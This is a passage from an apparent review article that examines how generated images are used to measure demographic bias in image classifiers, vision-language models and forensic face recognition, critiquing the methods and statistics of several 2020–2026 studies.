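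*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on named groups. The researchers gave 27 generators the same prompts, which combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two sexes and eight occupations. The prompts asked for a visible face turned towards the camera but did not otherwise mention appearance. Including extra prompts that left out one of the terms, the audit covered 51,300 faces. Three automatic scorers, each trained on different attractiveness ratings or labels, then rated the faces.

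The scorers themselves may be biased towards White faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. For each scorer, the table gives the average score for White faces minus the average for Black faces.

| Scorer | Photographs | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 |

A scorer that always adds the same bonus to White faces would add it in both columns, so that can't explain why the gap is larger for generated faces. However, the comparison can't rule out that the scorer responds more strongly to the same polish on a White face than on a Black one. Adjusting for apparent age, skin lightness, face fat, blur and 38 other facial attributes left 77% of the generated White–Black gap on SCUT and 99% on MEBeauty. Matching generated faces on age and skin lightness would therefore leave most of the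 difference in attractiveness.

Scores also depend on how the prompt labels people. Faces from prompts for "Nigerian" people scored lower than those for "Black" people, and "Mexican" faces scored lower than "Hispanic/Latino" ones. Two tests of the same model could therefore find different gaps because one uses a nationality in its prompts and the other uses a race.

How much this affects a fairness gap depends on how strongly the tested model reacts to attractiveness. Among people, the reaction may be modest. Alvero and colleagues had 570 US adults judge job applicants whose profiles carried either ordinary photographs or generated faces chosen for their looks. Earlier raters had given the generated faces 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness and the photographs 2.99, but the generated faces raised hireability ratings by only 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. In a small pilot with multimodal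 language models, the models could identify what the images showed but didn't consistently use it in their hiring judgements. People who had seen the generated faces also rated real candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability than people who had seen only photographs, a side effect that matters for studies with human raters.

Clothing and setting are harder to score automatically, so the evidence is mostly qualitative. For *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South wrote prompts about their own surroundings and looked for harmful results. Generators drew poor, dirty streets and homes for everyday prompts, sometimes even when the prompt suggested high status. They also showed members of an ethnic group from Karnataka in unexpected "tribal clothing". Because the participants were searching for failures, these examples don't show how often such failures occur.

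*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generators give named people stereotyped roles. Its prompts describe two people and leave open which one did what. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and one of them is struggling with the app. The researchers requested a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic for each of 70 English and 70 Korean prompts. They judged whether each picture followed the stereotype, reversed it or stayed neutral. The averages for the four commercial generators are as follows.

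| Format | Language | Stereotyped | Neutral | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | English | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Storyboard | English | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| Comic | English | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Photo | Korean | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| Storyboard | Korean | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Comic | Korean | 46% | 19% | 34% |

Both stereotyped and reversed results became more common from photos to comics, because a comic has to show who did what and fewer results stay neutral. Park and colleagues emphasise the rise in stereotyped results, but reversed results rose more, so the lead of stereotyped over reversed results shrank from 8 points to 1 in English and from 23 to 12 in Korean. For a fairness test that uses photo-like images, the 23-point lead for Korean photos is more worrying, because it means that translating prompts can make the pictures more stereotyped.

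### What generators draw badly or leave out

Disability is the best-documented case. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, gave 352 prompts to 17 generators and produced 20 pictures per prompt with each, or 119,680 in total. In every generator, prompts for a "disabled" or "mobility impaired" person mostly produced pictures with wheelchairs. The people shown were also much older than those for prompts that named no impairment. Older White women were 19.6 times as common for "mobility impaired" and 11.4 times as common for "disabled". Comparing these pictures with pictures of non-disabled people would therefore partly compare ages. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports similar results from an earlier experiment on four generators, in which disabled people also looked disproportionately sad.

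The wheelchair pictures also varied less than most others, and a common quality check can make this worse. Lichtenberg and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each picture matched a text describing a disabled person, and groups of pictures with wheelchairs or blindfolds scored highest. A researcher who discards low-scoring pictures would therefore keep the stereotypes and remove the more varied pictures.

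Pictures of people who are deaf or have other sensory disabilities have the opposite problem, because they sometimes show no sign of the disability. Lichtenberg and colleagues sorted all the pictures into ten clusters by visual similarity, and one cluster showed mostly people running, swimming or at the gym. Prompts for deaf, blind, mute, deafblind and "impaired" people each supplied 14% to 16% of this cluster, and prompts with no impairment supplied 17%. The disability seems to have made little visible difference in these scenes. A deaf runner may well look like any other runner, but a test can't measure how a model treats deaf people if nothing in the picture shows that they are deaf. Lichtenberg and colleagues left out cognitive and intellectual disabilities for a similar reason.

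Generators often represent an invisible trait with a symbol. The photos in the study by Park and colleagues used purple hair for mental illness, headphones for autism, a cross for a Christian and a white shirt and tie for a Mormon. When the prompt doesn't name a religion, generators leave out most faiths. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), around 83% of pictures for neutral prompts such as "a place of worship" were Christian. For "A religious Indian", *Going PLACES* reports exclusively Hindu imagery. A test of attitudes to religion that uses such pictures covers only believers who display their faith, mostly in one standard form.

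Some generators still have difficulty drawing scenes with two different people. In the study by Park and colleagues, the open models FLUX.1-Dev and SDXL gave neutral results 93.6% of the time, but this is weak evidence of fairness because they often left out the people and events in the prompt, much like the generators that Raj and colleagues first tried. The commercial generators could draw the scenes, but they also assigned which person struggled and which one helped.

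Wei and colleagues replaced every generated image in which their software found no face. For "fearful", they replaced 29.1% of the images from Wan2.1 and 20.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, often because the person had covered their face with both hands. If one group is shown covering their faces more often than another, replacing these images changes how the groups compare.

### Errors in the classifiers used for audits

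Many of these figures depend on another model with errors of its own. If a classifier labels some women as men, an audit will overestimate the share of men, and the audit's conclusion about the generator will partly describe the classifier. Let π be the true share of men, m the share of men whom the classifier labels as women, and w the share of women whom it labels as men. The measured share of men is then

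$$q=\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)\,w .$$

Gupta and Brown report that 76.4% of the people across all occupations were classified as men. If half were really men and the classifier made no mistakes on them, it would have to label 53% of the women as men to produce that figure, which Gupta and Brown reasonably consider implausible. But they also report a figure of 57.6% for ten traditionally female occupations, and mislabeling 15% of the women would be enough to produce that from an equal split.

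Their check can't rule out such a rate. One author looked at 50 random pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The sample would contain about 14 women, so if both disagreements were women whom DeepFace had labelled as men, the error rate for women would be about 14%. The other audits used different judges and checks.

| Audit | Source of the labels | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Brown | DeepFace | One author reviewed 50 generated pictures |
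| Wei and colleagues | FairFace | Generated faces with known prompts; 19 human raters |
| Alvero and colleagues | The prompt for groups, three scorers for attractiveness | Real photographs; 550 human raters |
| Lichtenberg and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, a VLM | No annotation by disabled people |
| Park and colleagues | Four of the authors | Close agreement on 390 pictures with more than one annotator |

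Wei and colleagues checked a demographic classifier in the most detail. They generated 4,000 faces for each emotion with prompts that specified gender, race and age, then compared FairFace's labels with the prompts. FairFace labelled at least 97% of the women as women and at most 2% of the Asian faces as White. But it labelled only 70% of the "happy" White faces as White, 72% of the "angry" ones and 80% of the "disgusted" ones.

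The lower figure for "happy" suggests that FairFace inflates the number of White faces under negative emotions, although Wei and colleagues take it as evidence against this. If the true share of White faces stayed the same, FairFace would count about a seventh more of them under "disgusted" than under "happy". The main result still holds, because an increase of a seventh would raise 49% to 56%, well short of 81%.

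Using the prompt as the correct answer is also partly circular. Wei and colleagues noticed that some generators drew people who looked Latino when the prompt said "Indian". The check counts this as a classifier error, although the generator may be at fault. A classifier can also look more accurate than it would be on varied faces if a generator draws every member of a group in the same stereotyped way, which makes the group easy to recognise. The scores of the 19 human raters have the same limitation, since they were also based on the prompts. The raters matched the prompt for 96% of Asian, 97% of Black and 89% of White faces but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. Wei and colleagues therefore merged those three groups into "Others", so their audit can't show whether a generator leaves one of them out.

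Labels for stereotypes are even less reliable than labels for gender. An automatic judge agreed with Park and colleagues' human labels on only 69.5% of the commercial generators' pictures. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) collected human ratings of pictures from five generators and found that established bias metrics only partly matched those ratings.

A classifier that works on older generators may also fail on newer ones. Alvero and colleagues used attractiveness scorers that placed Midjourney's faces 0.88 standard deviations above photographs for version 6 but only 0.36 above for version 8. In human ratings, the difference instead grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale. The scorers also rated faces from three recent commercial systems, including Google's Nano Banana Pro, no higher than photographs, but people rated all three sets higher. Alvero and colleagues suggest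 that scorers trained on real photographs may miss what makes newer generated faces appealing.

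## How tests built on generated people work

Researchers turned to generated faces because photographs often couldn't show why a classifier made more errors on one group than another. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of African and Scandinavian politicians, and all three made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues noticed that almost no light-skinned women in those portraits had short hair. A classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men would therefore seem to have trouble with dark skin. They proposed running experiments instead, by changing one thing about a face, leaving everything else alone and recording whether the classifier's answer changes.

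### Faces that differ in one attribute

Balakrishnan and colleagues used StyleGAN2, an older kind of generator that takes no text prompt. It turns a list of random numbers into a face, and a small change to the numbers makes a small change to the face. To find out how changes to the numbers affected the face, they paid people to rate 5,000 generated faces for skin colour, hair length, gender and other attributes. For each attribute, they used the ratings to calculate the direction in which to move the numbers to increase it.

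The directions overlapped at first, so that shortening the hair also made a face look more masculine. They corrected this by requiring the direction for one attribute to be at right angles to the directions of all the others:

$$z'=z+c\,v_j,\qquad v_j\cdot n_k=0\ \text{ for every } k\neq j .$$

Here z is the original list of numbers, c is the size of the change, $v_j$ is the corrected direction for attribute j, and $n_k$ is the original direction for attribute k. They used this method to generate 1,000 grids of eight faces, which they called transects. The faces in each grid combined light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and a male or female appearance.

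Five people then rated every face on each attribute and on how fake it looked. These ratings and those for the first 5,000 faces totaled 520,000 and took about ten hours to collect. The ratings replaced the generator's settings as the correct labels, so a face meant to be female counted as male if the raters saw a man. Discarding ambiguous and fake-looking faces reduced the set from 8,000 to 5,713.

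Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers. On a copy of the politicians' portraits, both did worst on dark-skinned women, just as the commercial systems had. On the generated faces, skin colour had almost no effect on their accuracy, but gender, hair length, age, make-up and facial hair did. The results on the generated faces therefore suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men to the training data, whereas the portrait results suggest adding dark-skinned women.

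The experiment explains a disparity measured with the portraits, but it doesn't overturn the 2018 result. It didn't test the commercial classifiers, and a classifier that fails on short-haired women will still fail more often on dark-skinned women wherever they wear their hair shorter than light-skinned women do.

The finding on skin colour also has a weakness, which Balakrishnan and colleagues discovered after collecting the ratings. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings. A classifier could use the earrings to recognise dark-skinned women, which would hide any effect of skin colour on its error rate. Nobody had rated earrings, so the analysis couldn't adjust for them. The generator also tended to add beards to men when it lengthened their hair, which may be why long hair didn't raise the error rate for men.

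Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the method to face recognition. They made six versions of each of 100 starting faces, a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (White, Black and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each version, for a total of 10,200 images. From these they formed 48,000 pairs, intending 12,000 to show the same person and 36,000 to show two different people.

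Generated faces don't show real people, so no record can confirm whether a face and its aged version are the same person. Liang and colleagues therefore asked nine people to judge each pair, dropped the two highest and two lowest answers, and averaged the other five. These judgements also prevent the recogniser from being marked wrong for matching two faces that were generated as different people but look nearly identical. Together with ratings of single images, the judgements came to 555,000 annotations.

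All three recognition models made the fewest errors on White faces. When the pose changed, one model did much worse on Black women, and when age changed, all three did worst on Black men. These results don't contradict the earlier finding on skin colour, because recognition is a different task and Liang and colleagues changed facial features along with skin colour.

The weak point is the human judges. People are better at telling apart faces from their own demographic group, and Liang and colleagues couldn't ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world. If annotators mistake two different Black people for the same person, a recogniser that correctly tells them apart is marked wrong. The answers showed no clear differences between groups, but the researchers didn't test the annotators on photographs of real people, for which the correct answers are known.

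### From a list of groups to a gap

Later tests mostly use text prompts, but they follow a similar sequence.

1. Researchers choose the groups and scenes. Wang and colleagues adapted scenarios from BBQ, the text benchmark, and Raj and colleagues took their activities from a classification of how people spend their time.
2. They generate a picture for each combination, or generate one picture and change the person in it.
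3. Software discards pictures that don't match the prompt, look unrealistic or contain nudity.
4. People check some or all of the remaining pictures.
5. The researchers give the pictures to the tested model with a fixed set of questions or labels.
6. They compare the answers between groups.

The second step determines which accompanying features can differ. In the simplest design, used in the two large question-answering sets, *VLBiasBench* and *VIGNETTE*, each group has its own prompt and the generator draws every picture afresh. A second design keeps one scene and changes the person. Fraser and Kiritchenko used it for their matched sets, PAIRS, and Howard, Madasu and colleagues used it in *SocialCounterfactuals* to produce much larger sets automatically. A third design is inpainting, in which software erases part of a picture and a generator fills the hole according to a new prompt. In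 *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision*, Lui, Chia and colleagues (2023) erased the person from a generated picture and had the generator draw someone of another race in the same place.

| Image set | What stays the same between groups | What the checks cover | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | The starting face | Ratings of every face for realism and seven attributes | Anything unrated, such as earrings |
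| Liang and colleagues | The starting face, pose and lighting | Realism, attributes and identity | Hairstyle and other unrated details |
| Fraser and Kiritchenko (PAIRS) | Most of the scene | Inspection of each set by hand | Small details of the background |
| Howard and colleagues | The layout of the scene | Match to the caption, similarity within a set, a visible attribute | Clothing, age and expression |
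| Lui and colleagues | Everything outside the person's outline | Occupation and realism before editing, race after it | The uniform, pose, age and sometimes gender |
| Wang and colleagues | The wording of the prompt, apart from the group | Match to the prompt, nudity, visible defects | Clothing, setting and lighting |
| Raj and colleagues | The activity named in the prompt | Identity, activity and confusing features in a sample | Clothing, setting, age and lighting |

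The amount of human checking varies widely. Wang and colleagues inspected all their pictures by hand. Lui and colleagues paid people to review 4,000 of their 24,000, and Raj and colleagues had 1,200 of about 24,700 reviewed. Reviewing a sample gives an estimate of how common a defect is, but it leaves the defective pictures in the test.

### One scene with the person changed

A small change to a prompt usually gives a completely different picture. To prevent this, Howard and colleagues used Prompt-to-Prompt. While a generator removes noise, it computes attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the picture. Reusing these maps for "an Asian male doctor" and "a Black female doctor" keeps the layout similar. If the generator reuses them for too many steps, the person can't change enough, and with too few, the scene changes as well. The researchers made 100 attempts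 with different settings for each caption, 5.4 million pictures in all, and kept 170,832, or about 3%.

CLIP did most of the filtering. Each picture had to reach a minimum CLIP similarity score with its caption, and CLIP had to detect the race, gender or physical trait in enough of the pictures in a set. In a sample of 100 sets, the check for visible traits raised the share of accurate pictures from 90.8% to 97.5%. But CLIP was also one of the six tested models. If it gives a picture of a female mechanic a low score for the caption "a female mechanic", the filter may remove the picture that would have revealed the problem. The filter may also favour stereotyped pictures, as CLIP's scores did for disability.

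The test gives a model a neutral caption such as "a construction worker" and retrieves the best-matching pictures. The score, MaxSkew, looks at the group that appears most often:

$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_g\ \ln\frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ among the retrieved pictures}}{\text{share of group } g \text{ if all groups were equal}} .$$

Six races and two genders make 12 groups, and the test retrieves 12 pictures, so each group should appear once. If four of the pictures show Indian men, the score is ln 4, or 1.39. Howard and colleagues report average scores of 0.98 for FLAVA, 1.02 for CLIP and 1.40 for ALIP on the occupations they set aside for testing, and conclude that all six models are significantly skewed.

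If 12 pictures were drawn at random from a large, balanced pool, the most common group would usually appear two or three times by luck, and the average MaxSkew would be about 1.0. By that standard, the scores for CLIP and FLAVA are no higher than chance. Chance isn't the only possible standard, because a model that looked only at the scene might retrieve one complete matched set and score zero. Still, a score of 1.02 doesn't by itself show that a model prefers any group. CLIP retrieved no Black women for "doctor", but a given group would be missing from about 35% of random draws. Evidence of a preference would be stronger if the same group were overrepresented or missing across many occupations.

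Howard and colleagues also trained CLIP further on their pictures, which lowered its MaxSkew score from 1.02 to 0.77 on occupations it hadn't seen in that training. On *VisoGender*, a set of real photographs, the score fell from 0.269 to 0.219. Scores on the two sets aren't comparable, because *VisoGender* compares only two groups, for which MaxSkew can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69. Howard and colleagues nevertheless take the lower scores on photographs as a sign that their own set reveals more bias.

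### Large question-answering sets

Wang and colleagues combined 46,848 pictures with questions to make 128,342 test items. To vary people's looks, they added a description of appearance to each prompt, chosen at random from 30 written by GPT-4. They argue that with enough pictures, the remaining differences in clothing and appearance have a negligible effect. This is true of random differences, but not if the generator tends to show one group in better clothes.

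Wang and colleagues inspected the pictures manually, mainly for broken or fused limbs and similar defects. A reviewer who rejects pictures with missing limbs could also reject an accurate picture of an amputee. All the filters together removed 17% of the pictures that combined race and gender but 45% of those about disability. Wang and colleagues reviewed the discarded pictures and found that the filters had not removed any type disproportionately, but they give the rates only for whole categories, not for the groups within them.

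Many of the multiple-choice questions can't be answered from the picture or the text, so the correct response is "unknown". LLaVA-1.5-7b got 0.3% of these questions right, compared with 73.5% of the questions that did have an answer. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, getting 98.8% of the unanswerable questions right and 55.3% of the others. These figures show how readily a model jumps to conclusions or refuses to draw them, but not whether it does so more often for one group than another.

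Another set of questions mentions a second group in words, as in "Compared with the man, is the person in the image competent?" With plain portraits, adding this comparison reduced the accuracy of InstructBlip-flan-t5-xxl from 77.2% to 67.5%. The pictures stayed the same, so the drop came from the text, which means a test that names groups in its questions measures how a model responds to words as well as to faces.

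Wang and colleagues repeated part of the test with pictures from two other generators, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The models' rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.968 or higher, but the sizes of the gaps did. In the storytelling test, the difference between religions for InstructBlip-flan-t5-xl was 0.182 with the original pictures, 0.239 with FLUX.1 and 0.283 with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Some of the increase may be due to chance, because the new sets of pictures were much smaller. The evidence therefore supports the rankings better than the sizes of the gaps. A separate run with real faces gave similar rankings.

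*VIGNETTE* builds its more than 30 million pairs from far fewer pictures. For men, Raj and colleagues list 167 identities, 75 activities and 12,525 pictures with activities, which is exactly one picture per combination. The same is true for women. Everything the benchmark measures about a Sikh man cooking, for example, depends on a single picture, and if he happens to look confused in it, he looks confused in every pair that uses it. Averages over all 75 activities are much more reliable because they use 75 different pictures.

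The questions cover what each person is doing, who is better at it or struggling with it, who has a trait such as honesty, and whom the user should choose for a role. The results often differed between kinds of question. The models tended to identify handsome people as struggling but chose them more often for roles, and they attached many negative stereotypes to Black, Moroccan and Nepali people but often chose them. Raj and colleagues conclude that bias in one kind of answer doesn't predict bias in another.

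They also checked how much the answers depended on wording. When they asked the same question in three ways, Llama 3.2 gave the same answer to all three in 59% to 70% of cases, depending on the question. In most of the tests, the answer options name the two identities. Replacing those names with "the left person" and "the right person" barely changed many selection rates but shifted some strongly, perhaps partly because models confuse left and right. They also ran the test without pictures. Llama 3.2 chose British, Scottish and Hispanic people more often with pictures than from the text alone, and Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese people less often. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the pictures, although that effect includes the clothes and settings the generator added.

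### Model bias or poorer edits

The inpainting test by Lui and colleagues appears to control the scene most tightly, which makes it useful for checking whether a gap comes from the tested model or from the pictures. They started with Stable Diffusion XL pictures of chefs, doctors, firefighters, mechanics and pilots. They used a model that answers questions about images to remove pictures that didn't show the right occupation or had distorted limbs. They then used other software to outline the person and had the generator redraw that area four times, adding "Black", "Caucasian", "Asian" or "Indian" to the prompt in turn. They kept a set only if FairFace classified all four people as the intended race, which left 1,200 sets per occupation.

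FLAVA and three CLIP models had to choose an occupation for each picture. When the choice was easy, such as "chef" or "server", results were almost identical for the four versions of each picture. When it was harder, such as "doctor" or "physician assistant", accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower for the Black versions than for the Caucasian ones, and 3.2 points lower for both the East Asian and Indian versions. Two of the CLIP models together labelled Black chefs as line cooks about twice as often as Caucasian chefs.

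A doctor and a physician assistant can look exactly alike, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the prompt. Lui and colleagues accept this and argue that a fair model should still choose "doctor" equally often for every race. That argument works if the four pictures depict a doctor equally well.

The method doesn't ensure that the versions of an image differ only in race. The outline encloses the whole person, so the generator redraws the white coat and stethoscope along with the face. The check for the right occupation came before the editing, and the later checks covered only race and obvious defects. Suppose 95% of the Caucasian versions show a stethoscope and only 85% of the Black versions do. If a model ignores race and answers "doctor" for 80% of people with a stethoscope and 30% of those without one, the difference in stethoscopes still produces a gap of 0.10 × 0.50, or five percentage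 points.

Lui and colleagues offer several reasons to blame the models. Human reviewers found no obvious defects in 85.1% of a sample of 4,000 pictures, and the rate didn't differ significantly between races. But with about 1,000 pictures per race, the comparison has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way, so it can't rule out a difference in quality about as large as the smaller accuracy gaps. Not every defect would cause a wrong answer, though. The reviewers also didn't judge whether the person in each picture looked like a doctor or a chef.

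In a second check, the researchers looked at ten sets for each non-Caucasian group. In each set, a model had recognised the Caucasian version but not the other one. Most of the pictures looked alike to the researchers. This check is useful, but the sample is small and a model may react to details that people overlook.

The pattern of results is more persuasive evidence of model bias. One CLIP model was 12 points more accurate for Indian and East Asian doctors than for Caucasian ones, which a general loss of quality in non-Caucasian pictures can't explain. A brief search of another CLIP model's training data also found that Black doctors were labelled as physician assistants more often than white doctors were. Both findings make some model bias likely, but they don't show how many of the 6.1 points it accounts for.

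The fairness score that Lui and colleagues use to rank the models has a related problem. For each set i, they calculate the standard deviation $s_i$ of the probability that the model gives to the correct occupation across the four versions. The score is

$$F=1-\operatorname{median}(s_i).$$

If the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, $s_i$ is about 0.08. The score ignores which race has the lowest probability, so it would be the same if the model favoured a race at random in each set. It therefore falls whenever any difference between the redrawn people, including their collar or pose, changes the model's probabilities. FLAVA scored 0.983 and the CLIP models between 0.835 and 0.884, but part of that difference could come from how sensitive each model is to small visual changes.

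The first edits had sometimes changed the person's gender, so the test was repeated with prompts that also specified it, and the order of the models stayed the same. The order was less stable for larger versions of CLIP. The version trained on two billion images scored 0.908 and OpenAI's scored 0.903, which reversed their earlier order.

Four further tests could separate model bias from poorer edits:

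- Redraw the same person several times without changing the race in the prompt. The variation in the answers shows how much of each model's score comes from editing alone.
- Cover the faces and other visible skin and run the test again. A gap that remains must come from the clothes, the pose or the quality of the picture.
- Redraw only the face and skin, and keep the original uniform. If the gap disappears, the redrawn uniforms probably caused it.
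- Start from pictures of people of each race, not mainly Caucasian ones. Lui and colleagues found that the original pilots mostly looked Caucasian. They expect this to matter little, because the software hides the original person before redrawing.

None of these tests requires a new kind of generator. Covering the faces would be the cheapest, since it works on the existing pictures.

### Tests of moral judgement

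Wang and colleagues mention two benchmarks that use generated scenes to test a model's values without comparing groups of people. Ch3Ef contains about 1,000 pictures, some from existing collections and others from DALL-E 3, with multiple-choice questions about human values. M³oralBench contains illustrations of short written scenarios from moral psychology. In each scenario, someone breaks a norm such as fairness or loyalty, and the tested model has to judge the behaviour.

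Here the image generator has to show what someone did and often why, which is harder than showing an occupation. A picture of a man taking a wallet from a table doesn't show whether the wallet is his. If a model labels the scene harmless, it may apply different values from the test's designers, or it may not have interpreted the scene as a theft. Asking the model to describe the scene before judging it would help distinguish these explanations.

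The generator also determines who is shown committing the offence. Park and colleagues found that generators often assign roles by stereotype when a prompt leaves them open. If most of the thieves are young men and most of the people who break a promise are women, a model could judge theft and broken promises differently partly because it judges men and women differently. Researchers could test this by generating images of each offence with several different people. They could also give the model the original written scenario to see whether the picture changes its judgement. The comparison with real faces in *VLBiasBench* can't resolve this, because it covers only questions about race and gender.

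## Generated and real images compared in face recognition and skin cancer detection

The most direct way to find out whether a generator distorts a fairness gap is to run the same test on generated and real images. The comparison is easiest to interpret when the task has known answers, such as whether two images show the same person or whether a skin lesion is a melanoma. Two studies, one of face recognition and one of skin cancer detection, have compared error rates in this way, and both conclude that generated images reveal much the same bias as real ones. The evidence is stronger for faces, but even there it supports a narrower claim than that conclusion.

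### A forensic test with generated people

Courts sometimes have to decide whether a suspect is the person in a blurred security-camera image. Face recognition software can help, but testing it for bias requires security-camera images of many people from every demographic group whose identities are known, and few such collections exist. Geradts (2026) therefore generated images of 4,991 fictional people from 18 ancestry groups for *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*.

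Geradts started with written descriptions that varied ancestry, gender, age, skin tone, hair and glasses. Two generators, Z-Image-Turbo and Qwen-Image-2512, turned the descriptions into passport photos. A vision-language model rejected photos that didn't match their descriptions, and he removed anyone whose face a recogniser scored as too similar to another person's. An editing model then placed the remaining people in 13 everyday scenes, such as a shop or a street. Software degraded copies of these pictures to resemble CCTV stills, with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and also simulated video from six types of camera. Eight recognisers, including a commercial system used in forensic work, compared 689,484 pairs of images.

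The main measure is the false match rate (FMR):

$$\text{FMR}=\frac{\text{pairs of different people that the recogniser matches}}{\text{all pairs of different people}}$$

For each type of image, Geradts chose a threshold that gave a rate of 1 in 1,000 across all groups, then calculated the rate for each group. The two people in each pair had the same ancestry and gender, so a recogniser couldn't tell them apart by those features.

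A court also needs to know how strong the evidence is. Forensic scientists express this as a likelihood ratio (LR):

$$\text{LR}=\frac{p(\text{score}\mid\text{same person})}{p(\text{score}\mid\text{different people})}$$

A likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000 means that the similarity score is 1,000 times as probable if the pictures show the same person as if they show two different people. To convert scores into LRs, a laboratory calibrates the recogniser on pairs with known answers. If pictures of different people from one group tend to get high scores, a high score is weaker evidence that two pictures from that group show the same person. Calibrating on a mixed population therefore overstates the evidence against suspects from that group.

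Geradts measured the problem by calibrating each recogniser once for everyone and once for each group separately. Compared with the average group, the shared calibration overstated LRs for Indonesian faces by 0.33 on a base-10 logarithmic scale and understated those for Northern European faces by 0.41. A reported LR of 1,000 would therefore correspond to about 470 for an Indonesian suspect and about 2,600 for a Northern European one. The difference between the highest and lowest groups, which Geradts calls the spread, was about 0.75, or more than a factor of five.

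On passport photos, false match rates hardly differed between groups. On CCTV stills and video, European faces had almost no false matches, while the rate for Afro-Caribbean, Indonesian, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces was two to three times the average. For the commercial system on video, the rate for Indonesian faces was 2.5 times the average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.7). Adjusting for image quality, gender, age, glasses, headwear and facial hair reduced the effect of ancestry on scores for pairs of different people only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations.

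The groups with the most false matches were also largely the same across recognisers. On video, the rank correlations between recognisers were 0.83 to 0.88, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the recognisers were tested on the same generated people. If a generator makes Indonesian faces too similar, every recogniser will produce more false matches for them.

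### Near-duplicates and a second generator

The generators produced more uniform faces for some groups than for others. With Z-Image-Turbo, Geradts removed 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. At those rates, keeping 300 people from each group would require about 1,000 West African candidates and about 405 Northern European ones. Across the groups, the correlation between uniformity and the false match rate was 0.71.

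Even a few near-duplicates can distort the measured false match rate when false matches are rare. Suppose a recogniser wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of clearly different people. If another 2 in 1,000 pairs are so alike that it matches them too, the measured rate rises from 1 to 3 in 1,000.

The removal rates depend on the filter as well as the generator. The filter, a face recogniser called ArcFace R50, removed one of any two people whose similarity reached 0.5. If ArcFace R50 has more trouble telling West African faces apart, it will also remove more West African people whom a human could tell apart. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people whether two generated faces showed the same person.

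Geradts partly separated the two causes by comparing the similarity among generated faces with that among real faces from the same groups. The recogniser's bias affects both sets, so it should largely cancel out. The generated faces were more alike than the real ones, and this excess was still about twice as large for non-white groups as for white groups. The generator therefore accounts for some of the uniformity.

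Filtering may also help explain the reassuring result for passport photos. The filter compared those photos directly, so it removed many of the pairs most likely to cause false matches, but it may not have removed enough. Geradts reports a similarity of 0.85 to 0.93 between each generated person and their nearest neighbour, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for real people. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a cut-off of 0.5.

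Geradts measured the effect of the generator by giving the same 1,008 descriptions to Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2 klein. The ranges below cover several open recognisers.

| Measure | Qwen-Image-2512 | FLUX.2 klein |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of different people | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Spread of LRs, all people | 0.70–0.94 | 0.37–0.48 |
| Spread of LRs, 593 people left after removing near-duplicates | 0.83–1.00 | 0.52–0.65 |
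| Rank correlation with the order of real groups | 0.75–0.82 | 0.36–0.46 |

Switching the generator to FLUX.2 roughly halved the spread across groups, although it made people look much more alike overall. Near-duplicates don't account for the lower spread. Removing them raised the spread for both generators, but FLUX.2's was still about a third lower.

FLUX.2 ranked the groups much less like the real faces did, so its smaller spread doesn't make it the better test. Geradts concludes that the generator affects the size of the measured bias but not its direction. With correlations as low as 0.36, the claim about direction can hold only for broad contrasts between groups. A researcher using only FLUX.2 could easily have ranked several groups in the wrong order.

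### What the real faces confirm

Geradts used four sets of real faces. FairFace supplied 65,351 adult faces in seven race categories, but it doesn't record who each person is, so he could use it to study only false matches. BFW and RFW contain several photographs of each person and divide people into four groups. SCface contains real surveillance images of 130 mostly Croatian people, too few to compare groups.

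On FairFace, the commercial system's false match rate for Indian faces was 2.5 times the median, compared with 2.1 times for Southeast Asian faces, 1.0 times for Black faces and 0.3 times for White faces. The correlation between the rankings from generated and real images was 0.75 for undegraded scenes (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.93) and 0.57 for CCTV stills. The next table shows the averages for six open recognisers on BFW and RFW. A positive likelihood ratio (LR) shift means the shared calibration overstates the evidence.

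| Group | FMR relative to average, BFW | FMR relative to average, RFW | LR shift, BFW | LR shift, RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 | +0.38 | +0.12 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 | +0.16 | −0.12 |
| Black / African | 0.72 | 1.63 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| White / Caucasian | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.54 | −0.11 |

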